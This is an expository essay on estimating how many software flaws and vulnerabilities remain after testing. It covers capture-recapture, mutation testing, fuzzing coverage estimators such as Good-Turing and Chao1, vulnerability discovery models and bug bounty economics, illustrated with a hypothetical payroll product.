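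Estimates based on a small overlap are unstable. If the reviewers had shared two flaws instead of three, the estimated total would be 150; with four, it would be 75. With no shared flaws, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 83 instead of 100 and still works when there is no overlap. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* argues that engineers should prefer an interval to a single number, which is good advice for overlaps this small.

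### Which way the estimate goes wrong

The formula relies on several assumptions. When one fails, it is usually possible to say whether the estimated total will be too high or too low:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws are equally easy to find | Some are easy and others hard | Too low |
| The reviewers work independently | They confer, or share the same habits and tools | Too low |
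| | They look for different kinds of flaw | Too high |
| Somebody matches duplicates correctly | They count two descriptions of one flaw as two flaws | Too high |
| | They count two different flaws as one | Too low |
| Every reported flaw is real | One reviewer reports things that aren't flaws | Too high |
| The program stays the same | Developers fix the first reviewer's finds before the second starts | Too high |

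The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is the most troublesome, because it is almost never true. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 18 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, or 26 in total. Both find about 16 of the same easy flaws and one of the same hard ones. The formula estimates the total number of flaws as 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. The reviewers have found 35 between them, so they would conclude that 5 remain, when 65 do.

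The estimate is too low because the first reviewer found mostly easy flaws, and the second reviewer does well on those. She found 17 of the first reviewer's 26, or 65%, but only 26% of all the flaws. If everyone finds the same flaws, this may mean that few are left, or only that few easy ones are left.

Duplicates are also hard to match, since one flaw can show up in several places and two people can describe it differently. In the example with 10 shared flaws, overlooking 4 of the matches would raise the estimate from 30 flaws to 50. Because the method assumes that the program stays the same, a company can't apply it to this year's penetration test and last year's. If the company repaired what last year's testers found, the two tests should have almost no flaws in common.

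### Tests on software inspections

Most of the evidence on these estimates comes from software inspections, in which several people read a document or some code and list its flaws. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in inspections to 1992, when Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs reported on 13 inspection meetings. Most of the meetings had turned up between 20 and 50 flaws. Nobody knew how many flaws the documents contained, so nobody could check the estimates against the true number. When Eick's group later asked the inspectors, they said the estimates seemed plausible, but this is a weak check.

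Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, one in 1994 with 12 software professionals and one in 1995 with 14. The documents in these experiments were requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Each contained 15 to 29 known flaws, which were real mistakes from the document's development that the experimenters had put back in. Six to eight people had read each document separately. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more from these readers and calculated what each team would have estimated.

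They compared six formulas, based on four sets of assumptions. The simplest set treats all flaws as equally easy and all inspectors as equally skilled. The others allow for differences between inspectors, between flaws, or both. For small teams, the median errors of three of the formulas were:

| What the formula allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
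| Differences between inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Differences between flaws | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the formula that allows for differences between inspectors is n₁ × n₂ / m. For a document with 29 flaws, an error of −45% means an estimate of 16. The true error may be worse, because the experimenters could only put back flaws that somebody had found, and the documents may have contained other, unknown flaws.

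Estimates from larger teams were more accurate. With four or more inspectors, the formulas that allow for differences between flaws had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend one of these, the jackknife, which uses how many flaws only one inspector found, how many two found, and so on. Some of the other formulas occasionally gave very inaccurate estimates, the worst of which, with three inspectors, was 15 times the true number.

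Since the estimates for small teams were usually too low, Briand and colleagues tried scaling them up by the typical error on the other documents. This corrected the median but increased the scatter. With two inspectors, the variance of the jackknife estimates rose by a factor of 3.7. Estimates for individual documents that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been about right became too high.

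Other studies broadly support the finding that the simple formula gives low estimates, but they differ on what to use instead. In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) simulated inspections that broke the assumptions. Allowing for differences between inspectors worked better than allowing for differences between flaws, and the jackknife estimates tended to be much too high. Briand and colleagues did not see this in the NASA data, and I would trust real inspections over simulated ones here.

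Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, judged the same results more harshly, calling the existing estimates "far too unreliable". That criticism is fair for teams of two or three, but a rough estimate can be good enough when a manager only needs to decide whether to have a document inspected again. El-Emam and Laitenberger tested this by simulating two-person inspections under 48 combinations of inspector skill, flaw difficulty and share of difficult flaws. Decisions based on Chapman's version of the formula were right more often than the usual practice of never inspecting again. That practice is easy to beat, since a literature review they cite found that inspections catch only 57% of flaws on average.

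*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) raises the more basic objection that there may be no total to estimate. Theorems by Turing and Rice imply that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves in a given way. From this, Spring concludes that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited, and that companies should put more effort into distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. The theorems rule out a general method for listing every vulnerability, but they don't show that any particular program has an endless supply. Still, an estimate of 30 flaws is best understood as 30 flaws that reviewers like these could find. Similar caution applies to fuzzing, for which *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts ecologists' methods for estimating undiscovered species.

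### Mutation testing

Mutation testing uses planted flaws to grade a set of tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The tool runs the tests on every mutant, and if at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the code for wage advances allows a request if the amount is less than or equal to the balance. One mutant allows it only if the amount is less than the balance. A test that requests $100 from a balance of $500 passes on both versions, so it doesn't kill the mutant. A test that requests the full $500 does, because the mutant rejects the request. Developers can use surviving mutants to see which tests to add, except when the change makes no difference to what the program does.

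Simon Fraser University introduces mutation testing by asking whether testers can stop once a program has passed all its tests. A high mutation score is a better reason to stop than high coverage, because the tests have to detect wrong results as well as run the code. But the score is evidence about real flaws only if tests that catch small artificial changes also catch programmers' actual mistakes. Supporters of mutation testing argue that competent programmers write code that is nearly right, and that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones.

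Some experimental evidence supports this. Researchers found that tests detected mutants about as easily as real faults from a widely used program. Faults that people had planted by hand in other programs were harder to detect than the real ones. Musa's textbook says the opposite about planted flaws, so the difficulty probably depends on who plants them and why. Someone building a challenge for testers may choose subtle flaws, while someone in a hurry may choose obvious ones. Mutation tools at least apply the same rules every time.

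The payslip flaw shows the limits of the method. A tool can delete a permission check and record whether any test fails, but the payslip page has no check to delete. The tests for that page could kill every mutant and still miss the flaw.

### Planted-bug benchmarks

Researchers use planted-bug benchmarks, such as LAVA and Magma, to grade tools that search for bugs. Each tool runs on programs with known bugs, and its score is the share it finds. They can do something similar with planted behaviors in AI models.

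A benchmark designer can generate artificial bugs automatically or put old, real bugs back into a program. Automatic generation can produce a large supply of new bugs, so toolmakers can't memorize the answers. But if the bugs all follow one pattern, a tool can score well by recognizing the pattern. Real bugs are more varied, but toolmakers may have studied them already. Somebody also had to find them in the first place, so a benchmark made from them probably leaves out the kinds that are hardest to find.

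Even a realistic benchmark measures the detection rate only for the kinds of bug it contains. A fuzzer that finds 90% of planted bugs that cause crashes would have almost no chance of finding the payslip flaw. It may also find a smaller share of crash-causing bugs in a program that is larger or takes more complicated input than those in the benchmark.

### Clean results with and without planted flaws

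The formulas for estimating the total don't help when testers find no native flaws. The seeding formula then gives zero remaining flaws, whether the testers recovered 40 of the 50 planted flaws or only 5. Capture-recapture gives zero divided by zero if both reviewers' lists are empty. Planted flaws are still useful, because the share recovered is an estimate of the detection rate, which is missing from the payroll company's report.

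Suppose the customer again starts with a 50% probability that the product has a serious flaw of the planted kind. If the testers recovered 40 of 50 planted flaws and found no native ones, that probability falls to 17% by Bayes' rule. If they recovered only 5 and found no native flaws, it falls to 47%.

The recovery rate also limits how many native flaws are likely to remain. Assuming that testers find each flaw independently, a product with two native flaws would have only a 4% chance of a clean result at a detection rate of 80%. At a rate of 10%, it would need 29 native flaws before that chance fell below 5%.

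If nobody planted any flaws, the customer can't tell which of these cases she is in and has to judge the testers by their scope, methods and past performance. If the company planted flaws and the testers found none of them, she at least knows that the clean result is very weak evidence.

For the payroll product, a useful set of planted flaws would include missing permission checks on several pages of the test copy, since such flaws would expose salaries. The company should mix them with other kinds, because a tester who finds one missing check will look for more. If ten are planted, the testers may be better at finding such flaws than they are in their ordinary work.

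## What it means when a fuzzer stops finding bugs

When testers find no real flaws, a company can still count the planted ones they found. Similarly, when no input crashes the program, a fuzzer still records thousands of different paths that its inputs take through the code. The rate at which new paths appear is a clue to how much the fuzzer has not yet reached.

### How a campaign runs

Suppose the payroll company fuzzes its timesheet import feature with AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a popular fuzzer. The campaign goes like this:

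1. Engineers compile the program with extra code that records which branches each input runs, a branch being one of the ways the program can go at a decision. They usually add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which makes the program crash when it misuses memory.
2. They supply a few valid timesheets, called seeds.
3. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random by flipping bits or by inserting and deleting blocks, and runs the program on the result.
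4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for an engineer to examine.
5. If the input runs a new branch, or runs a known branch far more often than before, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds.
6. The fuzzer goes back to step 3, often more than a thousand times a second.

Step 5 makes the fuzzer coverage-guided, or "greybox". A "blackbox" fuzzer skips that step and doesn't use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. Suppose the importer also accepts an old file format that begins with a particular four-byte signature. Four random bytes match the signature about once in 4.3 billion tries. But once an input matches, a greybox fuzzer keeps it and can build on it to explore the code that handles the old format.

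A graph of the paths a fuzzer has found against time rises steeply at first and then flattens out. When it is nearly flat, practitioners say the campaign is saturated. The fuzzer may have found almost every path it can reach, or it may be stuck at something like the four-byte code.

Engineers have had little guidance on when to stop fuzzing. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience.

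### Counting the behaviors seen once

In *STADS*, Böhme treats a fuzzing campaign as a biological survey. Each input is like an animal caught in the survey, and the path it takes through the program is its species. An ecologist who has caught many species only once should expect to find new ones soon. If every species has turned up dozens of times, probably few easily caught ones remain.

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, puts a number on this. If exactly one input has shown each of f₁ behaviors, and the fuzzer has run n inputs, then:

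chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs and has seen five behaviors exactly once. The chance that the next input will show something new is about 5 in 100 million. Only five of the inputs did something that no other input did, so if an input chosen at random had come last, it would have had a 5 in 100 million chance of showing something new. The next input is in almost the same position.

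If nothing has crashed yet, a crash would be a new behavior, so 5 in 100 million is also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 in 100 million for crashes alone, but doesn't show how much the fuzzer has left to explore. Fuzzers are fast enough that even these small chances matter. At 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer with a 5 in 100 million chance of finding a new behavior with each input should find one in about five and a half hours.

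Böhme's own example is a week-long campaign on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
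| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL's ordinary display shows how long ago the fuzzer found its last new path, which was misleading here. That time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark, when the fuzzer still had a lot to find, and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

The last row of the table comes from another formula from ecology, Chao1, which estimates the number of undiscovered paths as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 24 hours f₂ was 42, so about 107 paths remained. Böhme suggests that the researcher should probably stop at this point. But he let the campaign continue, and by the end of the week the fuzzer had found about 300 more paths, nearly three times the estimate. None of them caused a crash. Chao1 is meant to give a lower bound, so the extra paths don't contradict it, but a researcher who took 97.9% at face value would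 have been too optimistic.

Böhme then ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. For ffmpeg, which handles video, the average estimated share of paths found rose from 72% after 6 hours to 99% after 48, and the fuzzer found only about a dozen more paths in the remaining time. For the XML parser libxml2, the estimate after 100 hours was only 66%. This was a useful warning that many paths remained, since the average number found grew from about 7,700 to 10,800 when Böhme extended the campaigns to 800 hours.

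The encryption library OpenSSL was harder to judge. AFL's built-in stopping rule would have ended the OpenSSL campaigns after 6 hours, but the fuzzer found another 300 paths by 48 hours. Between 48 and 100 hours, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93% to 89%, because the estimated total grew faster than the number found.

For each program, the ten campaigns gave Good-Turing estimates within the same order of magnitude, so the estimates are repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. Nobody knew the true number of paths, so Böhme judged the early Chao1 estimates against those at 100 hours. He tested how well the formulas predict paths, not vulnerabilities.

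### When the odds change during the test

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the chance of triggering each behavior stays roughly the same throughout the campaign. This is true of a blackbox fuzzer but not of AFL, which changes its seeds based on the results of earlier inputs. After one input matches the four-byte code, paths that were almost impossible to reach become easy to reach. Böhme calls this problem adaptive bias.

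A fuzzer's curve can look flat too early. In one of the 100-hour campaigns on libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer seemed to have leveled off at around 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Early forecasts of coverage can also be too low. Ten minutes into the week-long campaign, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The ecologists' formula predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Later forecasts were much better. After one day, the formula predicted 97.8% coverage at the end of the second, and the fuzzer reached 98.6%.

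In 2018 Böhme was fairly unconcerned about adaptive bias because the errors in his experiments shrank as the campaigns went on. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns, so an engineer who relied on them would stop too soon. The paper analyzes the bias mathematically and proposes two new classes of estimator to address it.

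Estimates can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, which Lee and Böhme presented in April 2026, finds that ignoring the dependencies between parts of a program overstates the risk considerably. For example, an input that enters a function no earlier input had reached may run 30 new branches at once. An estimate based on branches then counts 30 behaviors seen once, although only one input did anything new. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the one from adaptive bias, so a simple Good-Turing figure for a greybox campaign is only a rough guide.

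A company can also set a stopping rule without estimating the risk. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when the fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes, and study how well engineers can predict that rate. This is a sensible way for the payroll company to manage its fuzzing budget, but the customer still doesn't know whether the importer is safe.

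### The price of the next bug

A company whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs might run it on more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) investigated how much this helps by fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Another 25 came from a Google test suite in which every program has at least one known vulnerability.

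The researchers simulated the thousands of machines by recording when each discovery happened and rescaling the clock, so that a discovery after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a discovery after one minute on 64. This assumes that all results are shared between machines instantly and without overhead, so the returns from adding real machines would be worse.

Adding machines makes it much faster to find the same bugs. One machine took just under six hours to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns crash, and 512 machines would do it in under a minute. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. If a company needs twice as many machines to find one more vulnerability in a day, it needs about 1,000 times as many to find ten more.

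The reason is that some bugs are far rarer than others. Suppose one bug appears once in a million inputs, another once in 10 million and a third once in 100 million. With ten times as many machines, a company finds the first bug ten times sooner, but finds only about one more bug in the same amount of time. The flaws in Adams's IBM data had a similar range of frequencies.

Reaching new code often took just as much computing. In 45 minutes of fuzzing the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did. The pattern is not completely reliable, though. Coverage of libxml2 rose suddenly and unexpectedly. Böhme and Falk extended those campaigns to three months to investigate, and found two separate phases that each fitted the pattern closely.

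Böhme and Falk apply the result to a hypothetical attack on Google, which was already fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines stop finding bugs, and Google uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. Böhme and Falk say an attacker with only twice Google's machines has at most a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. Still, finding more bugs takes many times more machines, which favors the defender. If the payroll company has fuzzed its importer for months, an attacker with the same fuzzer and a few machines is unlikely to do much better.

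The study provides less evidence about vulnerabilities than its scale suggests, because much of its data concerns coverage and the vulnerabilities in its test suite were already known. Böhme and Falk also removed the seeds that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs, because many campaigns that used them saturated almost immediately. Most of their campaigns started without seeds and lasted six hours, so applying the pattern to software that has been fuzzed for years is an extrapolation.

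### Spring's objection

Spring thinks fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities that remain. If a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds none, he says, it is unclear what anyone should believe about how many are left. He argues that the ecologists' methods don't carry over to fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the methods need independent samples, which fuzzing doesn't supply.

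The first reason is a good argument against capture-recapture on crashes but a weak one against Böhme's method, because a clean campaign has no crashes to match and the fuzzer identifies paths automatically. The second reason is more serious because it is close to the problem of adaptive bias. It applies to greybox fuzzers like AFL, but much less to a blackbox fuzzer that draws each input independently.

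Spring argues more broadly that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. This argument relies on Turing's proof about machines with unlimited memory. Listing all of a program's vulnerable states would require knowing whether the program ever stops, which no general method can determine.

Real computers have limited memory, so a program running in isolation has a finite number of states. But Spring calculates that 3.5 gigabytes of memory can be in about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion states, while cryptographers consider 10⁷⁷ possibilities too many to search. Even if engineers could replace every kilobyte with a single proven statement, the number of combinations would have about a million digits. Nobody can therefore check each state separately. However, we can't infer from this calculation how many of the states are vulnerable, and one proof can sometimes cover a huge number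 of them, as with the engineer's proof that pay below the overtime threshold follows a straight line.

Böhme could accept most of this. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, he describes his estimate as the chance that this fuzzer, or an attacker with a similar or weaker one and no more resources, will find a vulnerability, not as a count of the vulnerabilities in the program. That chance can be small even if there is always another vulnerability. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next vulnerability cost more to find than it is worth. Böhme and Falk's results suggest that they can, as long as the attacker only runs the same fuzzer.

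### What a flat curve leaves out

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never reaches. If the importer rejects every file without a valid digital signature, nearly all of the fuzzer's altered timesheets will fail at that check, and the curve will flatten within minutes. The estimated risk will be very low because the fuzzer has seen almost everything it can reach, even though it can reach very little of the code. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the reachable code by analyzing the program without running it. But Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, note that calculating the exact amount efficiently would amount to solving software verification.

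A fuzzer can also miss bugs that depend on something it doesn't vary. Böhme points out that most fuzzers don't change a program's environment, including the current date. If the overtime formula that goes wrong on 29 February takes the date from the computer's clock, any amount of fuzzing in June could miss the bug.

Other errors don't cause a crash. AddressSanitizer detects misuse of memory, but it can't detect that the importer has dropped a decimal point and recorded an employee's 7.5 hours as 75. The fuzzer may trigger such an error thousands of times and record each run as normal. It may do the same with an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers. Engineers can add checks for particular errors, such as a rule that nobody works more than 24 hours in a day, and a clean campaign is then evidence against those errors too.

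Finally, the estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different method. Someone who reads the importer's source code can see the four-byte code and type it in, even if a fuzzer is unlikely to guess it. Another fuzzer may change its inputs differently, so it may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a bug that AFL has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding. AI systems, for example, have found old bugs in code that had already been fuzzed extensively.

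## Vulnerability records and bug bounties as evidence of security

A fuzzing campaign is one search with one method, but once a product is on sale, anyone can search it by any method, and many people who find vulnerabilities report them. Suppose the payroll company publishes a list of every vulnerability that outsiders have reported: 12 in 2023, 9 in 2024, 5 in 2025 and none so far in 2026. The customer would naturally conclude that few flaws remain. Researchers have tried to test such conclusions on operating systems and browsers, whose vulnerability records are public.

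### The S-shaped curve

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for how many vulnerabilities people will have reported in a product by a given date. Researchers fit it to the record so far, then extend it into the future. The main example is a logistic curve that Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, compared with four other models. Its rationale is that people find few vulnerabilities in a new operating system because few use it. Finds speed up as it becomes popular, then slow down as users move to its successor and fewer vulnerabilities remain. If V is the number found so far, then:

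rate of discovery = A × V × (B − V)

V after time t = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

In the first equation, V stands in for growing attention and (B − V) for the shrinking supply. The three parameters are:

- **B**, the total that people will eventually find. The curve levels off there.
- **A**, which sets how fast the process runs. The rate peaks at AB²/4, when people have found half the total.
- **C**, which sets the starting point. The larger it is, the slower the start.

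To fit the curve, a researcher adds up the vulnerabilities month by month and has a computer adjust A, B and C until the curve runs as close as possible to the totals. The computer needs a first guess for B, which can come from the size of the program and the number of vulnerabilities per line in similar software. A statistical test then checks whether the remaining gaps are too large to be chance. Subtracting the number already known from B gives the number still to come:

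| | Known at the time | Fitted total (B) | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 50 | 49.15 | None |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 118 | 125.2 | About 7 |
| Windows XP | 88 | 107.5 | About 20 |

The curve passed the test for all three systems. But hardly anyone still used Windows 95 by then, so its total mostly describes the past. Windows XP was near the peak of its popularity, and its record fitted a different formula even better, one in which the rate of discovery kept rising and there was no total. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) cites a count of 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in one year, more than the fitted total for its whole life, although the two counts may follow different rules.

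Alhazmi and Malaiya say the curve flattens partly because people stop paying attention. B is therefore the number of vulnerabilities people will find before they lose interest, not the number in the product, even if the model fits perfectly. Alhazmi and Malaiya also warn that a model can fit the past well and still predict badly.

Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They fitted the logistic curve to 3,895 stretches of data. The fit was good in 1,526 cases (39%), clearly bad in 906 (23%) and inconclusive in the rest. The test was generous because they refitted the curve with each new month of data. A straight line gave the best predictions in the first year after release, and the logistic curve gave the best predictions from the 13th month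 to the 36th. A straight line never levels off, so the most accurate model for a young product can't be used to predict when its vulnerabilities will run out.

Nguyen and Massacci also found that researchers had not agreed on what to count. One set of memory errors in Firefox 13 appeared as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories and three each in its bug tracker and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Earlier studies often treated all versions of a browser as one product, even though a new version of Firefox could differ from the previous one in 30% of its code.

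*An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) found that the count of known vulnerabilities in long-lived software sometimes leveled off and then resumed its steady climb. This is the most worrying result for anyone relying on a flat curve. The paper suggests that the climb probably resumed because later versions inherited so much old code that people studying the new version also found flaws in the old one.

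### Whether finding vulnerabilities uses them up

The customer's reading of the list depends on vulnerabilities being few enough for people to exhaust the supply. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that they were, and thought that this undermined the case for looking for them.

His argument concerns a researcher who has just found a vulnerability. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers learn of the flaw and use it against everyone who is slow to install it. Suppose those attacks cost $1 million. If she doesn't report it and an attacker finds the same flaw, secret attacks will cost, say, another $250,000 before the public ones begin. Not reporting therefore costs $1.25 million if an attacker rediscovers the flaw and nothing otherwise, so reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. Spring thinks most software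 has a nearly endless supply of vulnerabilities, in which case the chance that an attacker will find the same one is tiny.

Rescorla therefore looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking. He took a 2003 copy of ICAT, the predecessor of the National Vulnerability Database, and counted the vulnerabilities found in each quarter after the release of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to the counts showed no significant decline for any of the four systems. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a product, from 1997 to 2000, and found a significant decline only for the 1999 group. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

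Rescorla's test for a decline also produced a clean result. The fitted line sloped downward for three of the four systems, but the counts were so small and irregular that chance could explain the slopes. The data are compatible with a constant rate, and also with a fairly substantial decline that the test was too weak to detect.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered him in 2006 with more careful data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and publish every change to the code. For each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they searched old versions of the code to find when the flaw entered. They called the 87 that were already there at the start of that period "foundational", and measured how quickly people found them.

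People reported 58 foundational vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a decline too large to be chance. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models from reliability engineering, and one fitted the data and predicted the next find acceptably. According to that model, the expected wait for another foundational vulnerability rose from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found 67.6% of the total. It is unclear what total this percentage refers to, because Alhazmi and Malaiya describe the same type of curve as growing indefinitely.

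Ozment and Schechter criticized ICAT for often leaving out older versions that a vulnerability affected. Rescorla knew about this problem, but argued that it would exaggerate a decline, so it can't explain why he didn't find one. A more likely explanation is that OpenBSD is unusual. Its developers' work on security may well have reduced its supply of vulnerabilities, but we can infer little from this about a product whose developers put in less effort. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

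Even in OpenBSD the decline was slow and uneven. Finding half of the foundational vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years. Late in the study, people found only two in each of two consecutive six-month periods, then seven in the next. Those seven had been in the code for about six years, including the whole of the quiet year.

### Quiet months after a release

Clark and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and measured the time from release to the disclosure of the first exploitable vulnerability. The median was 110 days. In 62% of the releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the second did after it, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. They call the longer first wait the honeymoon effect.

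The effect is real but moderate, since the first wait would be longer than the second in about half of releases even if people found vulnerabilities at random at a steady average rate. Some of the effect may come from people reporting vulnerabilities in batches, which shortens the second wait.

Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon mainly to the time attackers need to learn a new release. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected earlier versions, so it had survived while people used and attacked those versions. If the payroll company's release 5.2 goes three months without a vulnerability report, that would be normal for popular software, and the customer should not take much comfort from it.

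### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Suppose outsiders reported 12 vulnerabilities in the payroll product one year and 6 the next. The count could have fallen for any of these reasons:

- The company repaired old flaws faster than it added new ones.
- Fewer people looked, perhaps because a rival product became more popular.
- The company cut the rewards it pays for reports.
- People had found the easy flaws, and those that remain take longer to find.
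- The company changed its disclosure rules, for example by listing several related flaws as one.

OpenBSD includes software from other developers, who sometimes fixed several undisclosed flaws in one new version without giving details. Ozment and Schechter had to count each such bundle as one vulnerability. They warn that this may have made OpenBSD's supply of vulnerabilities seem to shrink faster than it did.

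Effort matters most, because it can reverse the meaning of the count. Here are three possible histories behind the same 12 and 6 finds:

| Hours of searching in the first year | Hours in the second year | Finds per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | Fell from 1 to 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 600 | Stayed at 1 |
| 1,200 | 300 | Rose from 1 to 2 |

In the top row, vulnerabilities have become twice as hard to find. In the bottom row, they have become twice as easy to find, perhaps because the company rushed out new features. That product is getting worse even though its public record is improving.

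Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, how long they spent or how skilled they were. If people spent half as much time on OpenBSD's old code in the second half of the study, the fall from 58 reported vulnerabilities to 28 would mean they were about as hard to find as before. Alhazmi and Malaiya had earlier tried replacing calendar time with an estimate of how much people used each system. Their model fitted very well, but they say the data it needs can be very hard to collect.

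Some evidence suggests that vulnerability counts depend on effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in repairing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software and two Apache server programs. For Mozilla, the number of repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This doesn't show which caused the other, since a project with more vulnerabilities may assign more people to repairs. Nguyen and Massacci note that researchers stopped looking for vulnerabilities in Firefox 2.0 after its retirement, and found new ones only as a by-product of studying later versions.

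### What a bounty buys

In a bug bounty program, a company offers to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The size of the reward gives some idea of how much searching the company can expect.

Suppose the payroll company pays $2,000 for a serious vulnerability, and the researchers it attracts could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. They will search as long as they expect to find one within 40 hours. Once the easy flaws are gone and the next one would take 60 hours, they leave and the reports stop. A criminal who could earn the same hourly rate elsewhere, but expects to make $50,000 from the stolen bank details, would still search for up to 1,000 hours. If the company then raises its reward to $5,000, researchers will search for up to 100 hours and the reports start again, although nobody has changed the code.

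A company can improve its vulnerability record by paying smaller bug bounties, since researchers may then report fewer flaws. A rise in reports after it raises the bounties is no reason to think the product has become less secure.

New participants also change the rate. Like a second testing firm, they help most when they can find flaws others miss, so a newcomer with an unusual skill can add more than many extra hours from the regulars. If the program pays only the first person to report each flaw, newcomers also make it less attractive to everyone, because a researcher may spend 40 hours on a flaw and then learn that someone else reported it the day before.

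Schechter had earlier suggested measuring security by price. In his proposed market for undiscovered vulnerabilities, the price would approximate the cost of the labor to find one, so buyers could compare two products directly. Ozment proposed an auction instead. In their joint paper, they suggest that the cost of finding a vulnerability may be a more valuable measure than the rate of reports, but complain that the organizations buying vulnerabilities kept their prices secret.

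The payroll company could do something similar by offering $50,000 to anyone who can open another customer's payslips on a test copy of its system. If nobody claims the money in a year, that is better evidence of security than a year without reports under a $200 reward. But it is good evidence only if capable people knew about the offer, spent time on it and had no other buyer who would pay more for the flaw.

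### When a new method arrives

AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities add effort and a new method to the search. When they find old flaws in heavily tested software, the number of recorded vulnerabilities rises suddenly, much as it would if the code had become worse.

If the flaws were in the code all along, the product was just as vulnerable during the years when no flaws were reported. The earlier testers may have reported honestly that they found nothing, but their detection rate for flaws of this kind was low. The wave of discoveries also makes the clean records of similar products tested in the same way weaker evidence of security, even if nobody has tried the new method on them yet.

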